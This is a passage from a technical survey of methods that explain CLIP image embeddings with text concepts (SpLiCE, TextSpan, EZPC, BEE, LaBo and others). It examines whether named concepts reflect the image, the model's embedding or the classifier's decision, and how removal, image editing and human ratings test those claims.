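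A cosine of 0.76 means an angle of about 41°, so the sum accounts for about 58% of the embedding's squared length. Two unrelated pictures in this model have an average cosine of about 0.3. At that similarity, the best sum of any two pictures would have a cosine of only 0.37 with a third. Addition therefore explains much of how CLIP represents two pictures side by side, but leaves a large part unexplained. Side-by-side pictures are also an easier test than real scenes, where objects overlap and interact.

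### Two words that point in similar directions

Suppose that the centred space has only two dimensions. "Sailboat" has the vector (1, 0) and "harbour" the vector (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. A photograph of a harbour without a boat has the vector (0.90, 0.436). It lies between the two words because harbours and boats so often share captions. Its cosine is 0.98 with "harbour" and 0.90 with "sailboat". These numbers are invented, and far higher than real ones. The following weights come from the SpLiCE formula:

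| Words in the dictionary | $\lambda$ | "sailboat" | "harbour" | "marina" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sailboat", "harbour" | 0 | 0.32 | 0.73 | – |
| "sailboat", "harbour" | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.62 | – |
| "sailboat", "harbour" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.38 | – |
| "sailboat" | 0.2 | 0.70 | – | – |
| "sailboat", "harbour", "marina" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

When the dictionary contains both "harbour" and "sailboat" and $\lambda = 0.2$, the explanation of the empty harbour includes "sailboat". The word disappears once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.57, although the photograph and its embedding haven't changed. If "harbour" is missing from the dictionary, the weight of "sailboat" rises to 0.70, because it is now the only word that can express what the harbour contributes to the vector.

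The last row adds "marina", which has the same vector as the photograph. "Marina" gets all the weight, and "harbour" gets none despite its cosine of 0.98. This is because any part of the photograph's vector that "marina" leaves unexplained points in the same direction as "marina", so no other word fits it better.

Removing near-duplicates from the dictionary only partly solves this problem. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between words and the same words preceded by "not", low enough for both to stay in the dictionary. After centring, the average was still 0.61. Overlap may also explain why SpLiCE's lists consist mainly of nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit". If so, CLIP may have encoded the colour even when "yellow" is missing from the list.

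### How often the obvious word is missing

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, measured how often SpLiCE leaves out the name of something the picture shows. For example, SpLiCE can give weight to "tiger" for a photograph of a tiger but none to "animal". They used 3,982 photographs of objects and 174 concepts whose names are in SpLiCE's dictionary. A multimodal language model judged which concepts each photograph shows, so the labels contain some errors. At $\lambda = 0.25$, SpLiCE used an average of 13.5 words per image. On average across the concepts, the word for a concept had zero weight in 92.7% of the photographs that showed it. For 41 concepts, the word had zero weight in every photograph that showed the concept.

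The weights had an AUROC of 0.536 for detecting the concepts, where 0.5 is chance. This sounds as if the words appeared at random, but the low figure comes almost entirely from omissions. The AUROC counts a tie as half a success. If a word had weight in 7.3% of the photographs that show the concept and never in any other, the AUROC would be

$$0.073 + 0.927\times 0.5 \approx 0.537.$$

The measured value is nearly the same, so these words seldom appeared for photographs without the concept. But the test covers common visual concepts, so it doesn't show how often rarer words such as "protester" appear when they shouldn't.

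Zhou and Gerych compared SpLiCE with directions calculated from labelled images. The simplest of these is the difference between the average embedding of images with a concept and that of images without it. Such directions reached an AUROC of 0.907, though with a newer encoder, SigLIP 2, and with labels, which SpLiCE doesn't need. Their own method, ConceptBasis, estimates all the concepts' effects jointly, so that it doesn't attribute to "red" what apples contribute. It also trains the directions to be closer to perpendicular. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.868. We would expect this, because a direction for "red" that leans towards "apple" can detect red things better as long as many red things are apples. A score may therefore predict a concept's presence well partly because it also responds to associated concepts.

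The instability also makes it hard to compare two embeddings through their word lists. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) applied SpLiCE to the texts that CLIP uses for classification. They studied prompt learning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that training adjusts to improve accuracy. Across 11 datasets, they used the same 10,000 words to break down the text embedding of each class before and after this training.

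On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-ranked words were still in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. For "Annual Crop Land", a class of satellite images, "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, while "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Kamiya and colleagues point out that correlated words can replace one another in the solution, so some of the change may come from the breakdown and not from the training. The appearance of "baseman" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt now has something to do with baseball. Applying the method to slightly reworded prompts would show how much the lists change when the meaning stays the same.

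Training tended to improve accuracy more on datasets whose word weights changed more, with a correlation of 0.64. This is weak evidence, because there were only 11 datasets and accuracy on one of them rose by 60 percentage points.

The top ten words were also only a small part of each decomposition. Kamiya and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which left about 450 words with weight for each trained prompt. The vectors rebuilt from these words had a cosine of 0.98 with the originals, but 450 words are too many to read as an explanation. Because the cosine was computed from the full list, it doesn't show how well the ten displayed words represent the prompt.

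### What a short list leaves out

Bhalla and colleagues checked how well CLIP works if the rebuilt vector replaces the original. With 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy stayed close to that of unmodified CLIP on most datasets:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

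The reconstructed vectors themselves were much less similar to the originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of reconstructions from a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors, though the random dictionary did far worse at classification.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. In their view, CLIP's embeddings contain both the meaning of an image and information that has no meaning, and SpLiCE recovers only the meaning. The rebuilt vector would then be just as useful as the original, even though it is far from it.

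The missing part could also be meaningful information that these tests don't need. Zero-shot classification uses only the image vector's scalar products with the class-name vectors, and the dictionary words lie in the same region as those names. A list that includes "cat" is enough to choose "cat" from 100 classes, even if it omits how many cats there are, where they are and whether a tail is visible. Random vectors may fit the embedding equally well overall, but they aren't chosen to preserve the differences between class names.

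A result on ImageNet supports this second reading. Many ImageNet classes are species and breeds whose names, such as "red-breasted merganser", are not in the dictionary. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names, accuracy rose considerably, so at least some of what the original dictionary missed was information about the species. Both explanations may be partly right. Training a classifier on the remainder $z - \sum_k w_k c_k$ would show how much meaningful information it contains.

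The reconstruction figures also have a high baseline, because SpLiCE adds the average image vector back before it compares the rebuilt vector with the original. If pairs of images have an average cosine of 0.3, the average vector alone has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ with a typical image, so reconstructions from any dictionary start with that much similarity before any words are added.

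Other checks of the words relied on CLIP or on people's impressions. Bhalla and colleagues compared each list with human captions by measuring the distance between their words in CLIP's embedding space. If CLIP places "sailboat" close to "harbour", a false "sailboat" counts as nearly right when the caption mentions a harbour. In a user study, people rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to the image than those from two competing methods, including the label-free bottleneck. The study covered 20 ImageNet photographs, all of which the methods had classified correctly.

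Bhalla and colleagues also tested the effect of removing words by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This shows that an edit can be fairly specific. But some drop was inevitable, because the detector compares the rebuilt vector with a text about glasses, and the edit subtracts the vector of that word. The drop is therefore weak evidence that SpLiCE had put the weight on "glasses" for the right photographs.

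### Is the vocabulary to blame?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, argue that a fixed list of words causes unavoidable errors. Suppose the image embeddings, the rows of a matrix $A = Z^* C^{*\top}$, are weighted sums of $k$ true concept vectors, the columns of $C^*$, and $C_W$ contains the word vectors. They prove that any reconstruction from the words satisfies

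$$\lVert A - Z C_W^\top\rVert_F \;\ge\; \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta, \qquad \text{if } \min_P \lVert C_W P - C^*\rVert_F \ge \delta.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is the smallest of the $k$ singular values of the true weights. The number $\delta$ measures how badly the words can express the true concepts.

The theorem is correct but weak when applied to SpLiCE. The matrix $P$ can contain any weights for any number of words, so $\delta$ is zero if the words span the whole space. In 512 dimensions, 15,000 words almost certainly do.

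The ban on negative weights isn't responsible either. The vectors that a dictionary can reach with non-negative weights form a region called a cone. Before centring, this cone is narrow. After subtracting the average, the vectors $u_k = t_k - \mu_{\text{txt}}$ add up to zero, and therefore

$$-u_j = \sum_{k \neq j} u_k.$$

The vectors in a centred dictionary sum to zero, so "minus tiger" equals the sum of all the other words. The dictionary's cone, which is the set of sums with no negative weights, therefore contains every vector that sums with negative weights can reach. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change this. SpLiCE's errors must therefore come from the penalty that keeps the list of words short. Consistent with this, SpLiCE matched CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 55.2%, when it used 512 words per image.

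In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) show that concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders can both be seen as choosing a set of directions whose non-negative sums form a cone. They also stress that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings equally well, so a small reconstruction error doesn't show that the chosen concepts are the right ones.

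One of their tests is relevant to SpLiCE's comparison with a random dictionary, though it used networks other than CLIP. They measured how much of a bottleneck's concept directions an autoencoder could rebuild with non-negative weights. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, an untrained autoencoder with random directions covered 91%, and a trained one only 1%. Yet the trained autoencoder's outputs predicted the bottleneck's concept scores much better, explaining 76% of their variance, compared with 20% for the untrained one. Random directions can rebuild vectors very well because they point everywhere. SpLiCE's failure to beat them at reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that its words are meaningless, and even a close reconstruction wouldn't have proved the words right.

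### Learning the directions before naming them

Some researchers look for directions in the image embeddings first and attach words later. Zhao and colleagues began by testing whether the embeddings have any structure, since without it their distribution would look the same after any rotation. They compared embeddings of ImageNet photographs with randomly rotated copies of those embeddings and found a clear difference, but they found none for embeddings of pure noise images.

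They then find the directions along which the photographs vary most and rotate them until each photograph has large coordinates on only a few. With a similar number of concepts, their rebuilt vectors were much closer to the originals than SpLiCE's were. We would expect this, because their method fits its directions to the images, while SpLiCE has to use the directions of existing words.

The naming problem remains. For each direction, Zhao and colleagues search a prepared list for the descriptions whose text embeddings align best with it. The descriptions chosen for a direction about butterflies on flowers fit well. Another direction grouped photographs of screws, but its descriptions mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds and a pencil factory. Drumsticks, reeds and pencils are long and thin, like screws, but a reader who saw only the words would picture the wrong objects.

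Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, keep the words but learn how to weight them. They object that SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image and ignores how images relate to one another. Their method, GRACE, starts from the cosine between an image and each word, then uses a small network to reduce the scores of irrelevant words. It also rotates the word vectors together, keeping the angles between them unchanged, so that they fit the image region better. The goal is for the rebuilt vectors to be as similar to one another as the original images were, and to lie closer to their own originals than to other images, rather than to reproduce each embedding exactly.

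Training also encourages similar weights for images or videos of the same category, such as those from the same location. Peirone and colleagues' example is that food concepts are more likely in a kitchen than in a sports video. They report a 10.6% improvement in agreement with human perception on one benchmark. But favouring a place's usual concepts could also add food to the description of a kitchen that has none, the same kind of error as adding a boat to an empty harbour.

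*Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) gives each concept a group of vectors instead of one. The vectors within a group are nearly perpendicular, which lets them cover different appearances of the same concept. When the method chose vectors for new images without knowing the labels, it still tended to choose vectors from the same group together. Two vectors can therefore belong to the same concept without having similar directions, which a dictionary with one vector per word can't represent.

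### Naming neurons

Researchers use the same kind of dictionary to name the parts of a network. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) proposed a method for naming single neurons in any image network. It runs a large set of photographs through the network, finds those that activate the neuron most, and uses CLIP to score each photograph on each word. It then chooses the word that fits these photographs particularly well compared with photographs in general, as measured by a weighted version of PMI.

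The photographs can have features in common that the neuron doesn't respond to. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied the method to directions in an early layer of a network that classifies animals. Each unit in such a layer responds only to a small patch of the picture, called its receptive field, which is too small to show a whole animal. The method named one direction "insects" when they gave CLIP the full photographs, but "verde", the Spanish and Italian word for green, when they gave it only the patches with the strongest response. Another direction's name changed from "underwater" to "blue".

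The direction apparently responded to green, so the first name was wrong for it, even though the photographs did show insects. Green surroundings often contain insects in these photographs, and CLIP could not separate the two using the full pictures. CLIP's bias towards objects may also have contributed to the error.

They also trained a network on dark cats and light dogs, so it would learn to rely on brightness. Its accuracy was 93% on such pictures but 69% on cats and dogs of any colour. The most important direction behind "cat" got the name "nightlife" from full photographs and "darkness" from the best patches of those photographs. But it got the name "ferries" from the strongest patches in the whole collection, so cropping doesn't always help.

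Some names had no visible connection to the pictures. A direction that seemed to respond to white got words such as "inbox" and "incorporate". In a network for handwritten digits, the direction for the digit one was named "makefile", a programming term. CLIP always ranks some word as the best match, even if no word in the dictionary fits.

### Naming attention heads

CLIP's own image encoder is easier to label because its output is a sum of contributions from its parts. Many come from attention heads, which work in parallel in each layer and move information between patches. After the encoder's final projection, each contribution lies in the shared space, so researchers can compare it directly with text. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses these comparisons to describe what each head does.

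Their algorithm, TextSpan, records a head's contributions for many images and picks the description that accounts for the most variation between them. It then removes that description's direction from the contributions and repeats the search on what is left. This keeps the list from filling up with synonyms, but each later description refers only to the variation that the earlier ones didn't account for.

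For some heads, the descriptions have an obvious theme. One list includes "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", which suggests that the head responds to the number of people. Another list has no obvious theme and includes "an image of samoa", "Urban nostalgia" and "A photo with the letter K". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates the labelling by giving ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and having it summarise each list. ChatGPT works from the descriptions, so its label will be misleading if they are.

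### Naming directions within a head

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide the heads further and do so without any images. A head transforms the information it moves with a matrix $W$, which they write as a sum of simple steps:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each step reads the input along one direction, $u_i$, and writes the result along another, $v_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. These directions are called singular vectors. In the CLIP model studied, each head has 64 such steps. Each $v_i$ is projected into the shared space and described with a few entries from ConceptNet, the database that post-hoc bottlenecks also use.

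They use several entries because the dictionary may have no single word for a direction. If a direction stands for a red apple and the dictionary contains only "red" and "apple", the single best match loses half the meaning. They add entries one at a time, choosing the one that best fits the remainder $r$ and then recalculating all the weights. This reproduces the direction well, but the lists often look incoherent even with five entries. Taking the five closest entries instead gives coherent lists that capture only a narrow part of the direction.

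Their compromise adds a bonus for similarity to the entries already in the list $S$, so that the next entry is the one with the highest value of

$$r\cdot c_k + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} c_k\cdot c_j.$$

This makes the lists more readable, but it also favours words associated with those already chosen. In the harbour example, the method would choose "harbour" first, leaving a remainder whose scalar product with "sailboat" is 0.11. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the similarity of "sailboat" to "harbour" adds a bonus of 0.24, more than twice that scalar product. A language model rated how coherent the lists were, but a list of things that usually occur together can be coherent even if the direction doesn't represent all of them.

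The longer lists do help to correct the impression given by a single word. One direction received "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Any one of these phrases would be misleading alone, but together they suggest that the direction stands for two of something.

The coherence bonus may also explain why Gentile and colleagues got more sensible words than Kamiya and colleagues when they studied the effects of training. After fine-tuning CLIP on flowers, Gentile and colleagues described the changes in the heads' matrices with entries such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". The studies also differed in that Gentile and colleagues changed the image encoder's weights, while Kamiya and colleagues changed only the prompts.

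Using the names to choose what to remove gives better evidence. Waterbirds is a dataset in which many birds appear against the wrong background, such as a seabird in a forest. Gentile and colleagues removed the singular vectors whose descriptions referred to backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 45.1%. Removing whole heads based on TextSpan's descriptions gave 68.0%. The names must therefore contain information about what these parts of the network do. But the test removed many singular vectors at once, so some of them may still have had the wrong names.

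## If an explanation names something that is not in the image, is it wrong?

An explanation that names something absent from the image is wrong about the image, but it can still be right about the model. The word it uses may correctly describe the embedding that CLIP made from the image, the reason a classifier chose a class, or both. It takes an experiment to find out, because a high score alone is not enough evidence.

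### A hammock at the sea

Ozdemir and colleagues' method, EZPC, explains in words why CLIP prefers one class name over others. For a photograph with the predicted class "sea", the ten most important concepts included "a beach" and "reefs", but also "a hammock" and "a paddleboard". They note that neither a hammock nor a paddleboard is visible in the photograph.

EZPC gives each concept $j$ a direction $a_j$ in the shared space. The direction starts as the text embedding of the concept's name, and training then adjusts it. For an image embedding $v$ and the embedding $t$ of a class name, the score of the class is

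$$\sum_j (v\cdot a_j)(t\cdot a_j).$$

Each term is one concept's contribution. "A hammock" contributes a lot if the photograph and the word "sea" both score high on the hammock direction.

"A hammock" is a false description of the photograph, but it accurately describes the embedding, which scores high on that direction. It also accurately describes EZPC's decision, because the hammock term is one of the ten largest in the sum for "sea".

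A concept can also score high in the embedding without affecting the decision. The following numbers are invented:

| Concept | Image's score | Score of "sea" | Contribution to "sea" | Score of "mountain" | Contribution to "mountain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a beach" | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| "outdoors" | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.025 |
| "a hammock" | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.012 |

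"Outdoors" is true of the picture and contributes more to "sea" than "a hammock" does. But it contributes just as much to "mountain", so it has no influence on the choice between the two. "A hammock" contributes 0.009 more to "sea" than to "mountain", even though there is no hammock in the picture. EZPC ranks concepts by their contribution to the predicted class alone, so its lists can include concepts like "outdoors" that didn't affect the choice.

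*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto) gives an example of a word that describes the picture but not what the classifier based its decision on. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, translates a classifier's features for the whole picture into CLIP's space and looks for the closest phrase. For a picture classified as "cat", it produced "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, first finds the few neurons that contributed most to "cat", then generates an image that activates them strongly and describes that image instead, which produced "whisker spots".

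When Yamauchi and colleagues gave such generated images back to a ResNet-18 classifier, it assigned the original class to 92% of them, so the images preserve much of what led to the decision. It is less certain that the phrases do, because CLIP picks them from a list that language models wrote for the predicted class. A list written for "cat" will contain "whiskers" whether or not the classifier used them.

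### Association as evidence

The model associates hammocks with the sea, and an explanation that lists only visible things would hide this association when the sea is not in the image. Users who want to predict where a classifier will fail need to know which associated objects or settings raise a class's score.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* uses such associations to audit datasets. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which words SpLiCE listed most often for the pictures in a class. In CIFAR-100, the top ten for the class "woman" included "bra" and "swimwear", while the only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". When they inspected the pictures, they found that at least 70 of the 600 in the class "woman" showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. In the ImageNet class of monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers"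 was a common concept, and nearly half of the validation pictures did contain purple flowers.

The same procedure gave "doll" as the seventh most common concept for the class "kimono", although all the pictures showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. Unlike "swimwear", which reflected something in the pictures, "doll" therefore reflected something about CLIP. The word lists alone don't show this difference, so a person had to look at the pictures to find it.

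An audit like this also doesn't show what a classifier trained on the dataset has learned. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, therefore examine the classifier's weights. Their method, BEE, trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. The weight vector $w_k$ of each class starts as the text embedding of the class name and moves during training. BEE collects concepts from machine-written captions of the training pictures, and a language model removes those that are related to any of the classes. For each remaining concept with text embedding $t_c$, BEE computes

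$$w_k\cdot t_c - \min_{k'} w_{k'}\cdot t_c,$$

which is high if the concept is much closer to class $k$ than to the class it fits least.

For the ImageNet class "fire truck", this pointed to firemen. To test it, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all the pictures without firemen. When firemen were present, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of the pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck", although none showed a fire truck. Firemen are not part of a fire truck, so an explanation limited to the truck's parts would have missed the cause of these errors.

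Directions taken from text may also depend less on the coincidences of one dataset than directions learned from labelled pictures. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's image representation into components and measured how much each one contributed to the score of a class name. Among pictures that scored high for a class they didn't belong to, it flagged those in which some component contributed far more than it does for real members of that class.

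The flagged cases fell into four groups:

- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involved writing in the picture.
- 57 involved misleading cues, such as things that often accompany the class.

On these cues, CLIP's text embeddings separated true members of a class from false ones better than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings did, but the text embeddings did worse with ambiguous words and writing.

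Fifty of the misleading cues came from earlier work that searched for them in ImageNet, and the linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels. The comparison therefore shows that text embeddings are less affected by ImageNet's coincidences, but it provides little evidence about coincidences in web captions, which the text embeddings were learned from. Better wording doesn't remove the misleading cues. Longer class descriptions and prompt templates improved the separation (AUROC) by 0.151 for ambiguous words and 0.117 for writing, but changed it by only −0.005 for misleading cues, within the margin of error.

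### What a reader takes from the word

The main objection to naming absent things is that people read explanations as descriptions of the image, not as statements about vectors. If an explanation of a skin-cancer diagnosis includes "irregular border", a doctor will assume the model detected one. If the border is smooth, the doctor can't tell whether the model wrongly detected an irregular border or responded to something else that usually occurs with irregular borders.

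The defence of association also doesn't show what the model responded to. "The model used the concept 'hammock'" could mean that the term labelled "hammock" is large, which anyone can read off the formula. It could also mean that the output would change if a hammock appeared or disappeared. Since the photograph of the sea contains no hammock, something else in it must have produced the hammock score, perhaps sand or blue water. Naming that thing would be a better explanation. Even if a hammock were visible, its surroundings could produce a high score. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that cats score about equally high for "tail" whether or not the tail is visible.

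The labels can also become inaccurate, because EZPC's training balances two losses, one that keeps each direction close to the embedding of its name and one that keeps the class probabilities close to CLIP's. On ImageNet-100, training with the first loss alone gave 1.3% accuracy on the 80 classes used in training and 0% on the other 20. A classifier that assigned every picture to the same one of the 80 classes would do about as well. This could happen because text embeddings lie in a narrow cone. If all the concept directions point roughly the same way, the sum mostly measures how close each class name is to that common direction, so the same class scores highest for every picture.

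The second loss fixes this by moving the directions away from the words. With that loss alone, EZPC matched CLIP's accuracy of 69.3% (the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two groups of classes). With both losses weighted equally, accuracy was 68.2%. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave the second loss 100 times the weight, EZPC followed CLIP's decisions more closely and accuracy rose to 69.2%, but concepts unrelated to the picture appeared among the top ten.

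Ozdemir and colleagues report that, even at equal weight, the average cosine between a learned direction and the embedding of its own name is only 0.65. Before training, the embeddings of two different names had an average cosine of 0.69, so the learned direction for "a hammock" may be further from the embedding of "hammock" than the embedding of an unrelated word is. This could be harmless if training mainly shifted all the directions together, since each could still be closer to its own name than to any other. Comparing every direction with every name would test this.

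### Removing a concept's contribution

We can test whether a concept matters by removing its contribution and seeing whether the output changes. Ozdemir and colleagues did this with 5,000 ImageNet-100 pictures. Subtracting the ten largest contributions changed the predicted class in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.4% for ten random ones. They conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts in its decisions.

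The test can't support that conclusion, because it is circular. EZPC's class score is the sum of the contributions, so subtracting the ten largest must lower it more than subtracting ten random ones. This would be true even if the directions had meaningless names. The test also uses only EZPC's scores, not CLIP's. The two chose the same class for 93% of the pictures in ImageNet-100, but for only 80% in CIFAR-100, the source of the sea photograph. Ozdemir and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful "by construction", which is correct for EZPC's own decisions, but for about one CIFAR-100 picture in five, EZPC explains a decision that CLIP didn't make.

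The test does show that the concepts left off the ten-item list a user would see are usually enough to produce the same prediction. Removing those ten left the prediction unchanged in 83% of the pictures. An average picture has 490 concepts with a contribution above 0.01.

Removing a concept is more informative when the result doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The result partly did when SpLiCE's edit deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from the embeddings of celebrity photographs, but Bhalla and colleagues also removed the two concepts from a linear classifier trained on SpLiCE's word weights. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. The classifier had learned from labelled photographs which words to use, so the first drop shows that the weights of these two words helped to predict glasses. The smaller drop for gender may mean that the classifier had also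 used glasses as a clue to gender.

BEE's regularisation experiment has a better control. Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from the training part of Waterbirds, so that waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that makes the weights of both classes equally similar to each suspicious concept, such as "forest" or "lake". Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% without the penalty and 46.6% with random concepts that were also unrelated to the classes. The choice of words therefore mattered, and the researchers measured the benefit on images, not inside the formula. The benefit was negligible when the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities (10.4%, against 9.6% without the penalty).

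Dreyer and colleagues remove components inside CLIP's own encoder. If $y$ is the CLIP score and $a_j$ the activation of component $j$, they estimate the effect of switching the component off as

$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

They then checked the estimate by setting components to zero. This check isn't circular, because later steps of the encoder rescale the whole vector and could have made the estimate wrong. Removing components in order of $R_j$ lowered the score much faster than removing them in order of activation. In the two largest models, some of the most active components seemed to contribute nothing to the score or even to reduce it. A feature can therefore be prominent in CLIP's representation without supporting the decision.

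None of these removals shows what a component or a word responds to in the picture. Dreyer and colleagues name their components by using another CLIP-like model to compare pictures with words, and that model could make the same associations.

### Changing the picture

People usually take such an explanation to mean that the model would decide differently if the named thing were absent or present, and editing the picture tests this. If adding a hammock to the photograph of the sea hardly changes the score for "a hammock", but replacing the sand with rocks lowers it, the explanation should have named the sand.

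The peafowl experiment is convincing because nearly all the errors went to the class that BEE had predicted. The other two cases that Păduraru and colleagues report are less clear:

| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct before | Correct after | Predicted wrong class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% ("fire truck") |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% ("American lobster") |
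| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% ("crossword") |

With shrimp and pasta, 52% of the pictures were classified as neither the dog nor the lobster. Some of the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to lobsters, for example if a plate of food takes up much of the picture. Adding a different dish would show how much of the drop was specific to shrimp. The researchers chose these cases as demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

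The generated pictures were also necessary to show that the classifier had learned the cue. The weights for "fire truck" start as CLIP's embedding of those words, which was probably already close to "firemen". BEE's score doesn't subtract that initial closeness, so a high rank could come from CLIP's text encoder alone. Tests with other networks suggest that ImageNet is at least partly responsible for the cue. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without CLIP recognised only 30.1% of the peafowl when firemen were in the picture.

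An edit can also change more than the named concept. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a medical version of CLIP. Two of its most influential components responded to red or pink tones, which they interpret as an irrelevant background feature. When they increased the red in the photographs, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. This is direct evidence that redness pushes the classifier towards "not melanoma". But the edit reddened the whole photograph, including the lesion, so it doesn't show that the classifier used the background. Reddening only the surrounding skin would test that.

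They also trained a second classifier on embeddings shifted randomly along the direction for redness, so that redness no longer helped predict the answer. Adding red lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The explanation was useful even if "background" was the wrong word for where the redness came from, because it identified the cue precisely enough for them to reduce its effect.

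### Asking people what they see

To check whether the words fit the pictures, which neither kind of test shows, Yang and colleagues had people rate LaBo's concepts in two ways. For factuality, people looked at pictures of a class and selected those showing a concept that the classifier weights heavily for that class. For groundability, they selected from the ten pictures with the highest CLIP score for the concept. Each score is the share of pictures selected. For "a hammock" and the class "sea", factuality would be the share of sea pictures that show a hammock, and groundability would be the share of CLIP's ten top-scoring pictures for "a hammock" that show one.

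Annotators saw two extra pictures from other classes each time, and Yang and colleagues usually discarded the answers of those who selected one. The averages over 11 datasets were:

| Version of LaBo | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Phrases chosen at random from GPT-3's | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Initial weights not based on GPT-3's phrases for each class | 14.1% | 20.2% |

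The two measures can differ widely. On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, the full method scored 37.8% on factuality but only 8.1% on groundability. Many of the phrases described the actions correctly, but CLIP gave its highest scores to pictures in which people didn't see what the phrase described. In the last row of the table, the classifier relied more on phrases that don't describe the class, although CLIP's scores for them matched what people saw somewhat better.

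When factuality is low, readers will often not find the named concept in the image. Low groundability suggests that the score measures something other than the concept it is named after, unless the dataset has fewer than ten pictures of that concept. High groundability is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only the ten highest-scoring pictures. If a dataset contained ten pictures of hammocks and CLIP ranked them first, groundability could be 100% even if the next thousand pictures were all empty beaches.

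People can't tell from a picture whether the classifier used a concept. In SpLiCE's user study, participants rated how relevant the words were to the picture and, separately, how relevant they were to the model's prediction. Bhalla and colleagues report a significant preference for SpLiCE for relevance to the picture, but not for relevance to the prediction. The participants saw only pictures, predictions and words, so their ratings of relevance to the prediction measure whether a reason sounds plausible. "Whisker spots" would sound like a good reason for "cat" even if the classifier had relied on cushions in the picture.

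## Which changes make explanations from text concepts more reliable?

Human labels for a few hundred pictures have improved concept scores more than any reprocessing of CLIP's own output. Other methods reduce the influence of a picture's surroundings, group words that CLIP can't tell apart, or replace the dictionary of text concepts with directions learned from images. Nobody has yet shown that any of them reliably keeps an absent concept from scoring as high as a visible one.

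### Splitting the score by attention head

CHILI, the correction that Kazmierczak and colleagues propose, leaves CLIP unchanged and splits its score into parts. This is possible because the image embedding is a sum of contributions, many of them from attention heads. Let $m_{i,l,h}$ be the vector that head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the final embedding from patch $i$. Its scalar product with the text embedding $t$ is that patch's share of the score:

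$$s = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{i,l,h} + \epsilon, \qquad A_{i,l,h} = m_{i,l,h}\cdot t.$$

The remainder $\epsilon$ covers everything that doesn't pass through the heads.

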